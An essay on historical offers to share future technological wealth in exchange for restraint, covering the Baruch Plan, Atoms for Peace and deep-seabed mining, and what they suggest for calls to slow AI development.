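# Promises to share future technological wealth in exchange for restraint: the historical record and its bearing on AI

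## What was promised, and what was asked in return

Since 1945 governments have several times offered a share of the wealth they expected from a new technology in exchange for restraint. The party that accepted would stop, limit or delay an effort of its own, such as a weapons programme or a mining claim, and later receive part of the gains as electricity, fuel, know-how or money. The United States made the first major offer of this kind in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed placing atomic energy worldwide under a single international authority. President Dwight Eisenhower made another in December 1953, in the speech known as Atoms for Peace. A third grew out of negotiations over the minerals of the deep ocean floor, which began in the late 1960s and led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982.

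These offers mostly failed to change what states did, and there is no agreement about why. The reason matters in practice, because a firmer guarantee might have won the recipients over if they doubted that the wealth would ever arrive, but not if they wanted security more than wealth.

A benefit-sharing offer is a promise to give another party part of a technology's future gains only if that party shows restraint. It differs from aid because it is conditional, and from an ordinary sale because the gains come later, so the two sides have to trust each other for longer than if goods and money changed hands together.

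### The five parts of an offer

Every such offer has five parts, and a change in any of them can decide whether it is worth accepting.

1. Who promises. The promisor is usually the leader, the party ahead in the technology, since a party with nothing in hand has little to share.
2. Who must hold back. Usually this is a laggard, a party that is behind but could still catch up. A state with no nuclear industry sacrifices little when it renounces the bomb; a state three years away from one sacrifices a great deal.
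3. What is shared. A promisor can cut off fuel or money if the recipient cheats. It cannot take back knowledge.
4. When it is delivered. Restraint normally begins at once. The longer the share takes to arrive, the longer the recipient has given something for nothing.
5. What binds the promisor. A treaty may do it, or a schedule under which each side releases the next instalment only when the other has paid the last, or a third party that already holds the goods. Sometimes there is only the promisor's reputation.

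In the table below, "fissile material" means uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction needed for a bomb. "The Area" is the legal name for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Deep seabed, 1969 to 1982 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs | The United States, which invited other nuclear powers to contribute | In practice, the states whose companies could mine |
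| Who must hold back | All other states, above all the Soviet Union; the United States would give up its own bombs later | Mostly weaker states, which would put what they received to peaceful use only | The same states and companies, which may mine only through the International Seabed Authority |
| What is shared | Know-how and the peacetime uses of atomic energy, through an Atomic Development Authority | Uranium and fissile material for farming, medicine and electricity | Revenue and other economic benefits, mining technology, training |
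| When it is delivered | In stages, after states ratify a treaty | At once, but in small amounts at first | Revenue only when commercial mining earns it |
| What binds the promisor | A treaty and a charter that sets out the stages | A presidential pledge, subject to Congress | A convention that binds only the states that join it |
| Outcome | The Soviet Union did not accept the plan, and it never took effect. | No settlement with Moscow followed, but an international agency opened in 1957 and civil nuclear technology spread. | Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, so there is no mining revenue to share. |

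### Three different structures

When the United States made its offer to the Soviet Union, its chief rival, in 1946, it led in atomic technology, but its own advisers had expected the lead to be short. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, argued in 1944 that the American and British advantage would last three or four years at most, and that after that only international agreement could give security. Under the terms of Baruch's speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after other states had renounced the weapon and a system of control was working effectively. Baruch also listed five offences that should always be punished, from illegal possession of a bomb to running unlicensed plants, but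 the list did not include failure to hand over the promised know-how.

Seven years later, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace Speech* that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years before and that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, possibly all of them. He wanted the Soviet Union to contribute, alongside the United States, to a common bank of nuclear material. The bank would mostly benefit weaker states, including those in what he called the "power-starved areas of the world". He said little about what those states would give up in return. The conditions came later, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the United Nations approved the agency unanimously in October 1956.

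For the deep seabed, the initiative came from countries without the means to mine it. They asked the countries that had the means, or soon would, both to hold back and to share. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) declared that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national limits until an international regime existed. Such resolutions do not by themselves make law, and this one had thin support, passing by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions. The convention of 1982 turned the demand into treaty articles. Under the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, the seabed beyond national limits (the "Area") and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind", no state may claim any part of them, and the Seabed Authority must provide for an equitable sharing of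 the benefits.

The seabed arrangement is unusual because the same party shares its wealth and accepts restraint. A state with mining companies would give up its freedom to mine as it pleased, hand over part of the proceeds, and help pass on the technology. In return it would mainly get legal security, because the convention does not recognize rights to minerals acquired outside its rules. States that lagged in mining technology were under the same prohibition, but they gave up very little by accepting it.

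The three cases therefore test different things, and any conclusion drawn from all of them has to allow for that. Only the offer of 1946 directly tests whether a rival will give up a decisive weapon for a share in future wealth. Atoms for Peace tests what happens when the reward is itself sensitive material, and the seabed case tests whether leaders will keep a promise to share income that does not yet exist.

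### What counts as failure

The Baruch Plan, which Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls revolutionary, failed in the sense that the Soviet Union refused it. A refusal is hard to interpret, because the recipient may have wanted a better offer or may have been unwilling to accept any. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, closely followed the Soviet position at the United Nations, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A government can bargain for years for the sake of appearances, and a leading country can make an offer that it expects its rival to reject. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes of control can attract broad but "tenuous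 and cynical" support.

A bargain can also fail because one party breaks it after accepting it, and that party may be the one that promised the reward. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although the reward there was relief from sanctions and not a share in a technology. Iran agreed to limits on its programme and to extensive inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, but reduced its compliance as the sanctions grew heavier. The paper also describes cheating by a party that had promised restraint. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons but ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff, which came to light only when scientists defected.

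In the last kind of failure, the parties accept the offer and the restraint holds, but the offer did not cause it. The deep seabed may be an example. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, reports that no company has applied to the Seabed Authority for permission to exploit minerals and that commercial mining has not begun anywhere. But the United States never ratified the convention, and it did not mine either. It issued four exploration licences under its own law in 1984, and the holders gave up two of them in the 1990s. For four decades it behaved much like the states inside the bargain, which suggests that something other than the promise of shared wealth kept companies from mining. The restraint may not last. The Metals Company, a mining firm, says it expects an American decision on its application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine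 Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) notes that the Authority's own mining rules remain unfinished and the terms of benefit-sharing unresolved.

Atoms for Peace fits none of these descriptions neatly. Many states accepted what it offered, and the debate is about what they did with it and what they would have done without it. The second question arises for every accepted offer.

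### Commitment, relative gains and dual use

A commitment problem exists when a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have a reason and the power to break it. Suppose the owner of a café asks her best cook not to open a rival café across the street, and promises him half the profits from the fifth year on. By the fifth year the cook has lost the site and the customers he might have had, and the owner could keep the money. If he foresees this, he opens his café now, though both might have been better off under the deal. A court could enforce the café owner's promise, but no court has comparable power over states. Baruch raised this problem from the American side when he said that a country about to relinquish a winning weapon needs "more than words to reassure it", and a Soviet diplomat could have raised it about the promised know-how.

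Relative gains are what a party gains compared with its rival, rather than in total. If a miller offers one bakery a 5 per cent discount and a competing bakery 20 per cent, both would save money. The first may still object to the arrangement, because its competitor will use the larger saving to undercut it. Similarly, when a deal would make two states richer, a state that fears the other wants to know which of them will be stronger afterwards. This concern fades when the parties have no reason to expect a fight.

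A technology is dual-use if the same material, equipment or knowledge serves both peaceful and military ends. Some fertilisers, for example, feed crops but can also go into explosives. Atomic energy was dual-use from the start. Baruch warned that once peaceful plants stood in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

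The usual remedy is safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA can inspect facilities and report what it finds, but must leave sanctions to the UN Security Council and individual governments. Inspectors can also establish whether a recipient has diverted its fuel, but they cannot make a promisor deliver what it promised.

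### Five explanations

A recipient that weighs an offer carefully will compare the value of carrying on with the value of the promised share, discounted for delay and for doubt about delivery. For example, if a recipient discounts the future at 7 per cent a year, a share worth 100 in twenty years is worth about 26 today, or about 13 if the recipient sees only a 50 per cent chance of delivery. These figures are invented, but they show how an offer that looks generous to the promisor can look poor to the recipient.

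There are several rival explanations of why these bargains succeed or fail. One is that states value security over wealth, so a state that fears a rival will not trade a decisive weapon for any likely amount of prosperity. Another is that the materials and training offered as a reward for restraint also make it easier to abandon that restraint. A more favourable view is that the bargain works with non-rivals, because a state with no pressing need for the weapon gives up little and may accept a moderate reward. It may also be that the wealth is too distant, and that governments and companies will not make real sacrifices for income that is decades away and may never come. A final explanation is that the promise is not credible, since the recipient expects the other side to keep the gains for itself once it has secured its lead. Several of these could be true at once, and different cases may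 have different explanations.

The question has returned with artificial intelligence because those in the lead are again asking others to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown that would need China's cooperation, and for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), what cooperation would look like on those terms. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, asks why Chinese companies would agree to slow down when they are trying to close the gap and Chinese policymakers do not think a crisis is near. Wasil and colleagues propose an inducement that has been offered before, which is to share safe applications of the technology with states that join an agreement.

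## The view that rivals do not trade security for wealth: the Baruch Plan

The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan, made while Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, is the best evidence that rivals do not trade security for wealth. But several people had shaped the offer over two years, and they disagreed about what to share and who should act first.

### From Bohr to Stimson

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of international control to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first atomic test. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and start negotiating. In a July 1944 memorandum, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he weighed the "temporary advantage" of having the weapon first against a "perpetual menace to human security". Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful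 Technology* summarises his terms as a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. Bohr did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to the weapons.

In a note of 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek an agreement on its control (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

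Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, repeatedly changed his mind about what the Soviet Union should give in return for atomic information. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to share none without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal rule within the Soviet Union. By June 1945 he would also have accepted international control itself, or a settlement over Eastern Europe. In September 1945, shortly before he retired, he dropped these conditions and proposed what Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a "covenant" with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would hold off from their own atomic work, while Britain and the United States would promise not to use the bomb and would give the Soviets a share in the civilian uses of atomic energy.

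Stimson's proposal came closer than any later American one to a plain exchange of wealth for restraint, but it was less detailed than most. He suggested no safeguards or penalties, and some who heard him in Cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

In November 1945, Vannevar Bush proposed a sequence of steps. Scientists would first exchange basic research through a UN agency. Inspections would follow, and governments would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, and finally practical know-how, which they would promise to use only for commerce. Last, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a looser version to Moscow, in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. President Truman was upset that passages on the stages were missing, and Byrnes had to restore them.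 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission that would study the problem.

### The mechanism of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The committee recruited consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March the State Department published their work as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Its foreword offered it as a basis for discussion and "not as a statement of policy".

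The consultants rejected a simple ban because they thought enforcing one would take "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" and would give no security (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Inspectors would have to judge motives, they argued, because a national uranium mine or large reactor looks much the same whatever its owner intends. They proposed instead to outlaw national mines and plants, so that the mere existence of one would be the violation.

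International control would start with ore. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, do all the mining and refining, and keep the stockpiles. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that this was feasible because uranium was indispensable for making explosives or power on a large scale, no common material could replace it, and rich deposits lay in relatively few places.

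Next the consultants divided atomic work into dangerous and safe. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium that fuels a bomb), or turning these into a weapon. Only the Authority would do such work, including enriching uranium, running plutonium-producing reactors and researching atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science and operate small research reactors. More doubtfully, the consultants also counted as safe a power station of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts if it ran on "denatured" fuel.

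Denaturing was meant to let the Authority supply fuel to plants it did not run. An element can exist in several forms, called isotopes, which behave alike chemically but differ in their nuclei. The Authority would mix a second isotope into the uranium-235 or plutonium to make it unsuitable for explosives but still usable in a reactor. It would then lease the mixture to governments. Because it still owned the fuel, its engineers could visit the power stations both to give advice and to inspect them.

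This leased fuel was a large part of the wealth on offer, but the consultants acknowledged its limits. The fuel for a safe power station had to come from a dangerous plant, which would generate about as much power as the station did. About half of all atomic power would therefore remain an international monopoly. The Authority also could not license any national power stations until it had built up a stock of fuel, which would take several years. The existing American reactors ran too cool to generate electricity.

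Finally, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one nation seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the consultants relied on this balance, since they did not expect a UN guard to hold a plant against the host country's army. They estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give its neighbours time to respond.

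### Why denaturing did not work

Time magazine called the sentence on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the scheme. Twelve experts from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, were more cautious in a statement on denaturing issued in April 1946. The statement, which Oppenheimer signed, appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

They explained that ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope, but a separation plant could. The plant would be of the same general type as Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site in Tennessee, but smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had a secret plant would need only months. For some of the materials, denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but still possible.

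Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was speculative at the time and that history has not supported it. Its failure mainly reduced the benefits the Authority could share, because if leased fuel could be diverted to weapons, the Authority would have to license fewer national power stations or inspect them far more closely. The monopoly on ore would not have lasted either. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the planners believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable.

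But none of this explains the Soviet refusal. A government worried about denaturing would have asked for stricter control of fuel, and the Soviet counter-proposal left fuel under national control.

### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he changed it. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. He left most mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. His plan began with a survey of raw materials, with no matching American disclosure, and put off the disposal of American bombs until the end.

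Summerscales contrasts *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which relied on trust, with the Baruch Plan, which relied on enforcement. The two differed less in the order of their steps. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also made control of raw materials the Authority's first task and left the date for handing over American plants and bombs to negotiation. It reassured American readers that if its proposals broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", a prospect that could alarm a Soviet reader.

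Baruch added the demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. It attracted most of the argument but probably mattered least. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all saw that a veto could not protect a great power that broke the treaty, because the other signatories would then be free to act as they chose, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that by then Baruch had stressed the point so much in public that he could not easily back down.

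### Gromyko's reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He reversed Baruch's order by proposing that states first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Since only the United States had any, it would disarm before inspectors had looked at anything in the Soviet Union. Two UN committees would then organise the exchange of information and see that states kept to the agreement.

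| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko's proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium. | Inspectors survey raw materials, with no matching American disclosure. | States ban atomic weapons. |
| Who runs the plants | The Authority runs all dangerous ones and does the mining. | The Authority owns or manages only the dangerous ones; private firms may mine. | National governments |
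| American bombs | Negotiators fix the date later. | The United States gives them up last. | The United States destroys them within three months. |
| Punishment | Other states respond to a clear warning sign. | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each state sets penalties in its own law, and the veto stays. |

Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet leaders expected anyone to accept this. The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change using cables that Sergey Radchenko obtained from Stalin's papers. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the delegation, complained that its "passive defense" made it look hostile to any kind of verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international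 control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, though he did not agree to international ownership of the plants.

Baruch put his final text to the Commission on 5 December. The vote at the end of the month was ten in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, although they describe the ten as Commission votes, while Holloway places it in the Commission. The total of twelve supports Holloway, because the Commission then had twelve members and the Council had eleven. The text of Baruch's proposals that Gromyko sent to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946) also mentions a report due from the Commission to the Council by 31 December, the date Atomic Archive gives for the vote. The Soviet Union did not need to vote against the plan at that point, because it could veto it in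 the Council.

According to Atomic Archive, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the text in Gromyko's telegram, which bans the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and provides for the disposal of existing ones. The dispute must have been about timing. The ban would take full effect only after a series of stages, and the Commission would decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had little reason to expect a favourable ruling from a Commission that had voted ten to none, with only Poland also abstaining.

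### The case that no share would have been enough

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, some weeks before Stimson described his covenant and ten months before Baruch spoke. In that sense he had made his choice before he had an offer to consider, and he did not slow the programme while the diplomats talked in 1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate by the historian Vladislav Zubok that the Soviet bomb programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, and the war had devastated it, yet its government spent the money on a weapon when the country needed housing, food and machinery. A government willing to spend that much on a bomb is unlikely to give it up for a promise of future wealth.

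The cables also support this view. As the Wilson Center summarises them, Stalin and Molotov discussed a ban on atomic weapons, general arms reductions, and the wording of clauses on inspection. The summaries do not show either man asking for more reactors, better terms for fuel or faster access to know-how, requests one would expect from a government bargaining over its share. In November 1948 the Soviet leadership considered quotas for atomic production and judged them useless without a prohibition of the weapon. However, most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, so they show how Stalin handled the talks after Gromyko had given his answer in June, and do not record the decision behind that answer.

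Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Holloway takes the remark from a 2009 biography by Gromyko's son, so it is second-hand as well as late, though few people knew the Soviet position better than he did. But if Stalin wanted a bomb because Truman would keep his, a believable plan for American disarmament might have influenced him, while a larger share of atomic electricity still would not have.

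Accepting the plan would also have reduced the Soviet Union's existing security. Foreign inspectors would have learned where its mines and laboratories were, and that information could have been used to choose targets. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe name several American generals, among them Curtis LeMay, who favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum: the Soviet Union must accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities. American war planners at the time had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about the country, and a survey of Soviet resources would have helped them considerably.

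Oppenheimer's group recognised in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that, as things stood, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic programmes of their own. Stalin chose a secret programme. Molotov came close to saying so in public in October 1946, when he warned the General Assembly that one side's bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other.

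### The case that the offer was badly made

Henry Wallace put the main objection to Truman in July 1946 and attacked the plan publicly in September. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play. The Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, factories to make more, long-range bombers, and bases covering half the globe. Wallace said Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at the start, and in effect telling it that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little early on and could stop the process after learning what it wanted to know.

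American officials do not seem to have wanted an agreement very much. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it once had and continued the talks for propaganda. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Much of that confidence came from General Leslie Groves, the former head of the Manhattan Project. He usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they needed only four.

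Groves was also optimistic because he was secretly working to corner the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust set up for this purpose controlled 97 per cent of world output. Baruch's own government was therefore trying to gain control of the ore while he was proposing common ownership of all of it.

Oppenheimer, whose ideas Baruch had adapted, later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He criticised American leaders for working through UN forums with little diplomatic power instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. But he also put some of the blame on the Soviet Union. In a 1948 passage that Summerscales quotes, he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer".

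This evidence weakens the Baruch Plan as a test. The United States never offered Stalin the best terms it could have, so we cannot infer from his refusal how he would have responded to them. But the evidence does not establish that he would have accepted. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, but a government can be interested in a document without being willing to accept its terms, especially when the document describes a rival's technology. The softer terms that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 had no visible effect on the Soviet programme.

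If an American negotiator had taken Wallace's advice and made disclosure mutual, the Soviets would have declared their ore, and the Americans their ore and their bombs. The Americans had only about seven bombs, though one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196. Mutual disclosure would have been fairer and would have answered Wallace's complaint that the exchange was one-sided, but it would still have required inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Better drafting could have reduced that problem but not removed it.

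### The benefit as a threat

Soviet delegates at the United Nations also objected to the reward itself. They argued that an authority which owned the atomic plants could hold back a country's economic development.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed distributing the large production plants among countries to maintain a strategic balance. These plants were to supply about half of all atomic power. Needing electricity would not entitle a country to a plant, though a country that got one could choose the site within its borders. Governments might have to bid against one another for the power stations supplying the other half, and the Authority would own the fuel. The consultants also expected new discoveries to make some safe activities dangerous. They asked how the Authority might then withdraw those activities from national hands, but left the question for later.

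For a government that centrally planned its whole economy, this meant letting an outside body decide how fast a major industry could grow. Soviet officials also did not expect the body to be neutral. Skobel'tsyn thought that any international control organisation would probably be American in practice. Baruch's December text, as Gromyko cabled it, included a reassurance that the Authority should interfere as little as possible in national economic plans, but it also said that the Authority's decisions should guide the national bodies in charge of atomic energy.

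If the Soviet objection was sincere, a larger offer would have made matters worse. Doubling the number of power plants promised to the Soviet Union would also have doubled the share of Soviet electricity that foreigners controlled. On the other hand, the Soviet army could have seized any plant on Soviet soil in a crisis, and the consultants had intended this to be possible.

It is hard to tell how sincere the economic objection was. The Soviet government had already decided to build a bomb and could not easily give that as its reason for rejecting the plan, while a complaint about foreign control of industry would find sympathy in poorer countries. The issue of foreign control does not appear in the summaries of Stalin's correspondence with Molotov. It is probably best to treat the objection as a real worry that was not decisive.

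### More than one sufficient cause

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that the talks would probably have failed even without some of the causes. They point to the problems of staging and monitoring, weak support for the plan among American officials, Stalin's commitment to the bomb, and the growing quarrels over Germany, Poland, Romania and Iran. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

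Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes that might have changed the outcome. Stalin could have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The Soviet Union could have settled for junior status, or the two countries could have been equal in conventional and nuclear strength. Leaders could have cared far more about the long-term danger of an arms race. The United States could have crippled the Soviet programme by force. The list does not include a larger share of atomic wealth. Zaidi and Dafoe were not asking specifically about benefit-sharing, so the omission is not a finding, but it fits the view that wealth was irrelevant.

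A failure with several sufficient causes is weak evidence for any single explanation. If Stalin's determination was enough to sink the plan, the outcome cannot show whether American bad faith would also have sunk it, and vice versa. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is one case, in which a single large shock might have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to study what people did at particular moments rather than rely on the result. They also say that historical work on the Soviet side is thin, so their account rests mostly on American material. American doubts and manoeuvres are well documented, but Soviet motives have to be inferred from some cables, a late recollection, and what Stalin did.

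Stalin's actions are still fairly persuasive evidence for this view. He started his bomb program early, spent heavily on it, and showed no interest in bargaining over benefits. Probably no share of atomic wealth that the United States could have offered in 1946 would have persuaded him to hold back. It is less clear that a rival would also refuse wealth it could already see. No nuclear power station existed anywhere in the world when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and the arms race began in earnest.

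## The view that the gift carries the danger with it: Atoms for Peace

When Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for four years, so it was too late to offer Moscow atomic electricity in exchange for not building one. He made a smaller request, that the United States and the Soviet Union contribute bomb material for other countries to put to peaceful use. The two contributed almost nothing, but the technology spread. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

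Critics of the programme think such a bargain undermines itself, because the reward also shortens the recipient's path to a bomb.

### One bank with two aims

Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to keep contributing to the common bank of nuclear material, which an international agency would guard. Governments would settle the ratio of contributions in private talks. He saw it as an advantage that the scheme could begin before any agreement on worldwide inspection, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko.

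Eisenhower did not mention safeguards in his Atoms for Peace speech. A declassified American study in the National Security Archive notes the omission but argues that the need for them was implicit, because the plan would fail if material went back from peaceful uses into weapons.

The bank was supposed to draw down the American and Soviet stockpiles and attract other states to peaceful uses of the atom.

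The drawdown would have favoured the United States. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, connects it with NSC 68, a 1950 American strategy paper. American planners feared a "critical date", expected by mid-1954, when the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs. They assumed that about half would reach their targets, enough to hit the hundred largest American cities. Removing fissile material from both sides and limiting new production might postpone that date indefinitely.

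As an invented example, suppose the United States has material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union for 100, and each contributes enough for 40. The United States would lose 4 per cent of its stock and the Soviet Union 40 per cent. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. A Soviet planner could make the same calculation, and no amount of electricity for third countries would have changed the Soviet Union's relative loss.

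The plan also had a practical flaw. NSC 68 had recognised that real control would mean destroying every plant able to make fissile material in quantity. Eisenhower's bank left the plants running, so the stockpiles would shrink only if governments deposited material faster than they produced it.

### What the bank received

Instead, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. The American numerical lead fell from 24:1 to about 11:1.

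The United States promised the International Atomic Energy Agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match what other states gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union promised 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The Soviet share was about 1 per cent of the three pledges, and it was to come in low-enriched form, which nobody could use directly in a bomb. Apart from minute quantities, none of the promised material ever reached the agency in Vienna, which never needed a store for nuclear material and recruited no guards.

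Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, thinks no inducement would have persuaded the Soviet Union to cut deeply into a stock that was still small. An American government paper published online by ICAAD, an advocacy group, reports that Moscow did not take up the disarmament half of the proposal but cooperated somewhat on peaceful uses.

This fits the view that rivals do not trade security for wealth, but it adds only a little to the evidence from 1946. The United States was expanding its arsenal more than fifteenfold, and in 1954 its Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which meant it might respond even to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. We cannot tell from this how Moscow would have treated an offer from a leading country that was also holding back.

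### Molotov's warning

The Soviet government first repeated the objection it had made to Baruch, that governments should renounce nuclear weapons before they discussed anything else. It also objected to the proposed reward, access to peaceful nuclear technology.

In the spring of 1954 Molotov told Dulles that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world, because reactors that generate power also make plutonium. Dulles doubted it. Fischer quotes the diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed about the technology. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, Smith recalled, the best answer the Americans had was "ways could be found". Smith told this story in 1982, but the Soviets had already made the same argument in a note of January 1954, warning that promoting peaceful reactors could intensify the arms race.

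On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would set up an agency with or without Soviet participation. In November its UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency should act as a clearing house for requests and not take custody of fissile material. A pool without Soviet deposits could not reduce Soviet stocks, so the plan had largely lost its original arms-control purpose, leaving the promotion of nuclear technology.

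The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955. David Holloway writes in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that it did so because it hoped to gain political influence and scientific collaboration, and wanted to keep the United States from dominating peaceful atomic energy. He also finds that Moscow supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. It thus helped weaken the rules meant to contain the spread of bomb material, a danger it had itself warned about. Molotov's warning was correct, but it was probably also a convenient argument against an American initiative.

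### How the safeguards became weak

American officials understood the danger before the agency opened. A memorandum in the National Security Archive records Baruch's complaint that control of peaceful uses seemed to have dropped out of consideration. The official who heard him replied that the problem was very much on his colleagues' minds, and that they and the Russians had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

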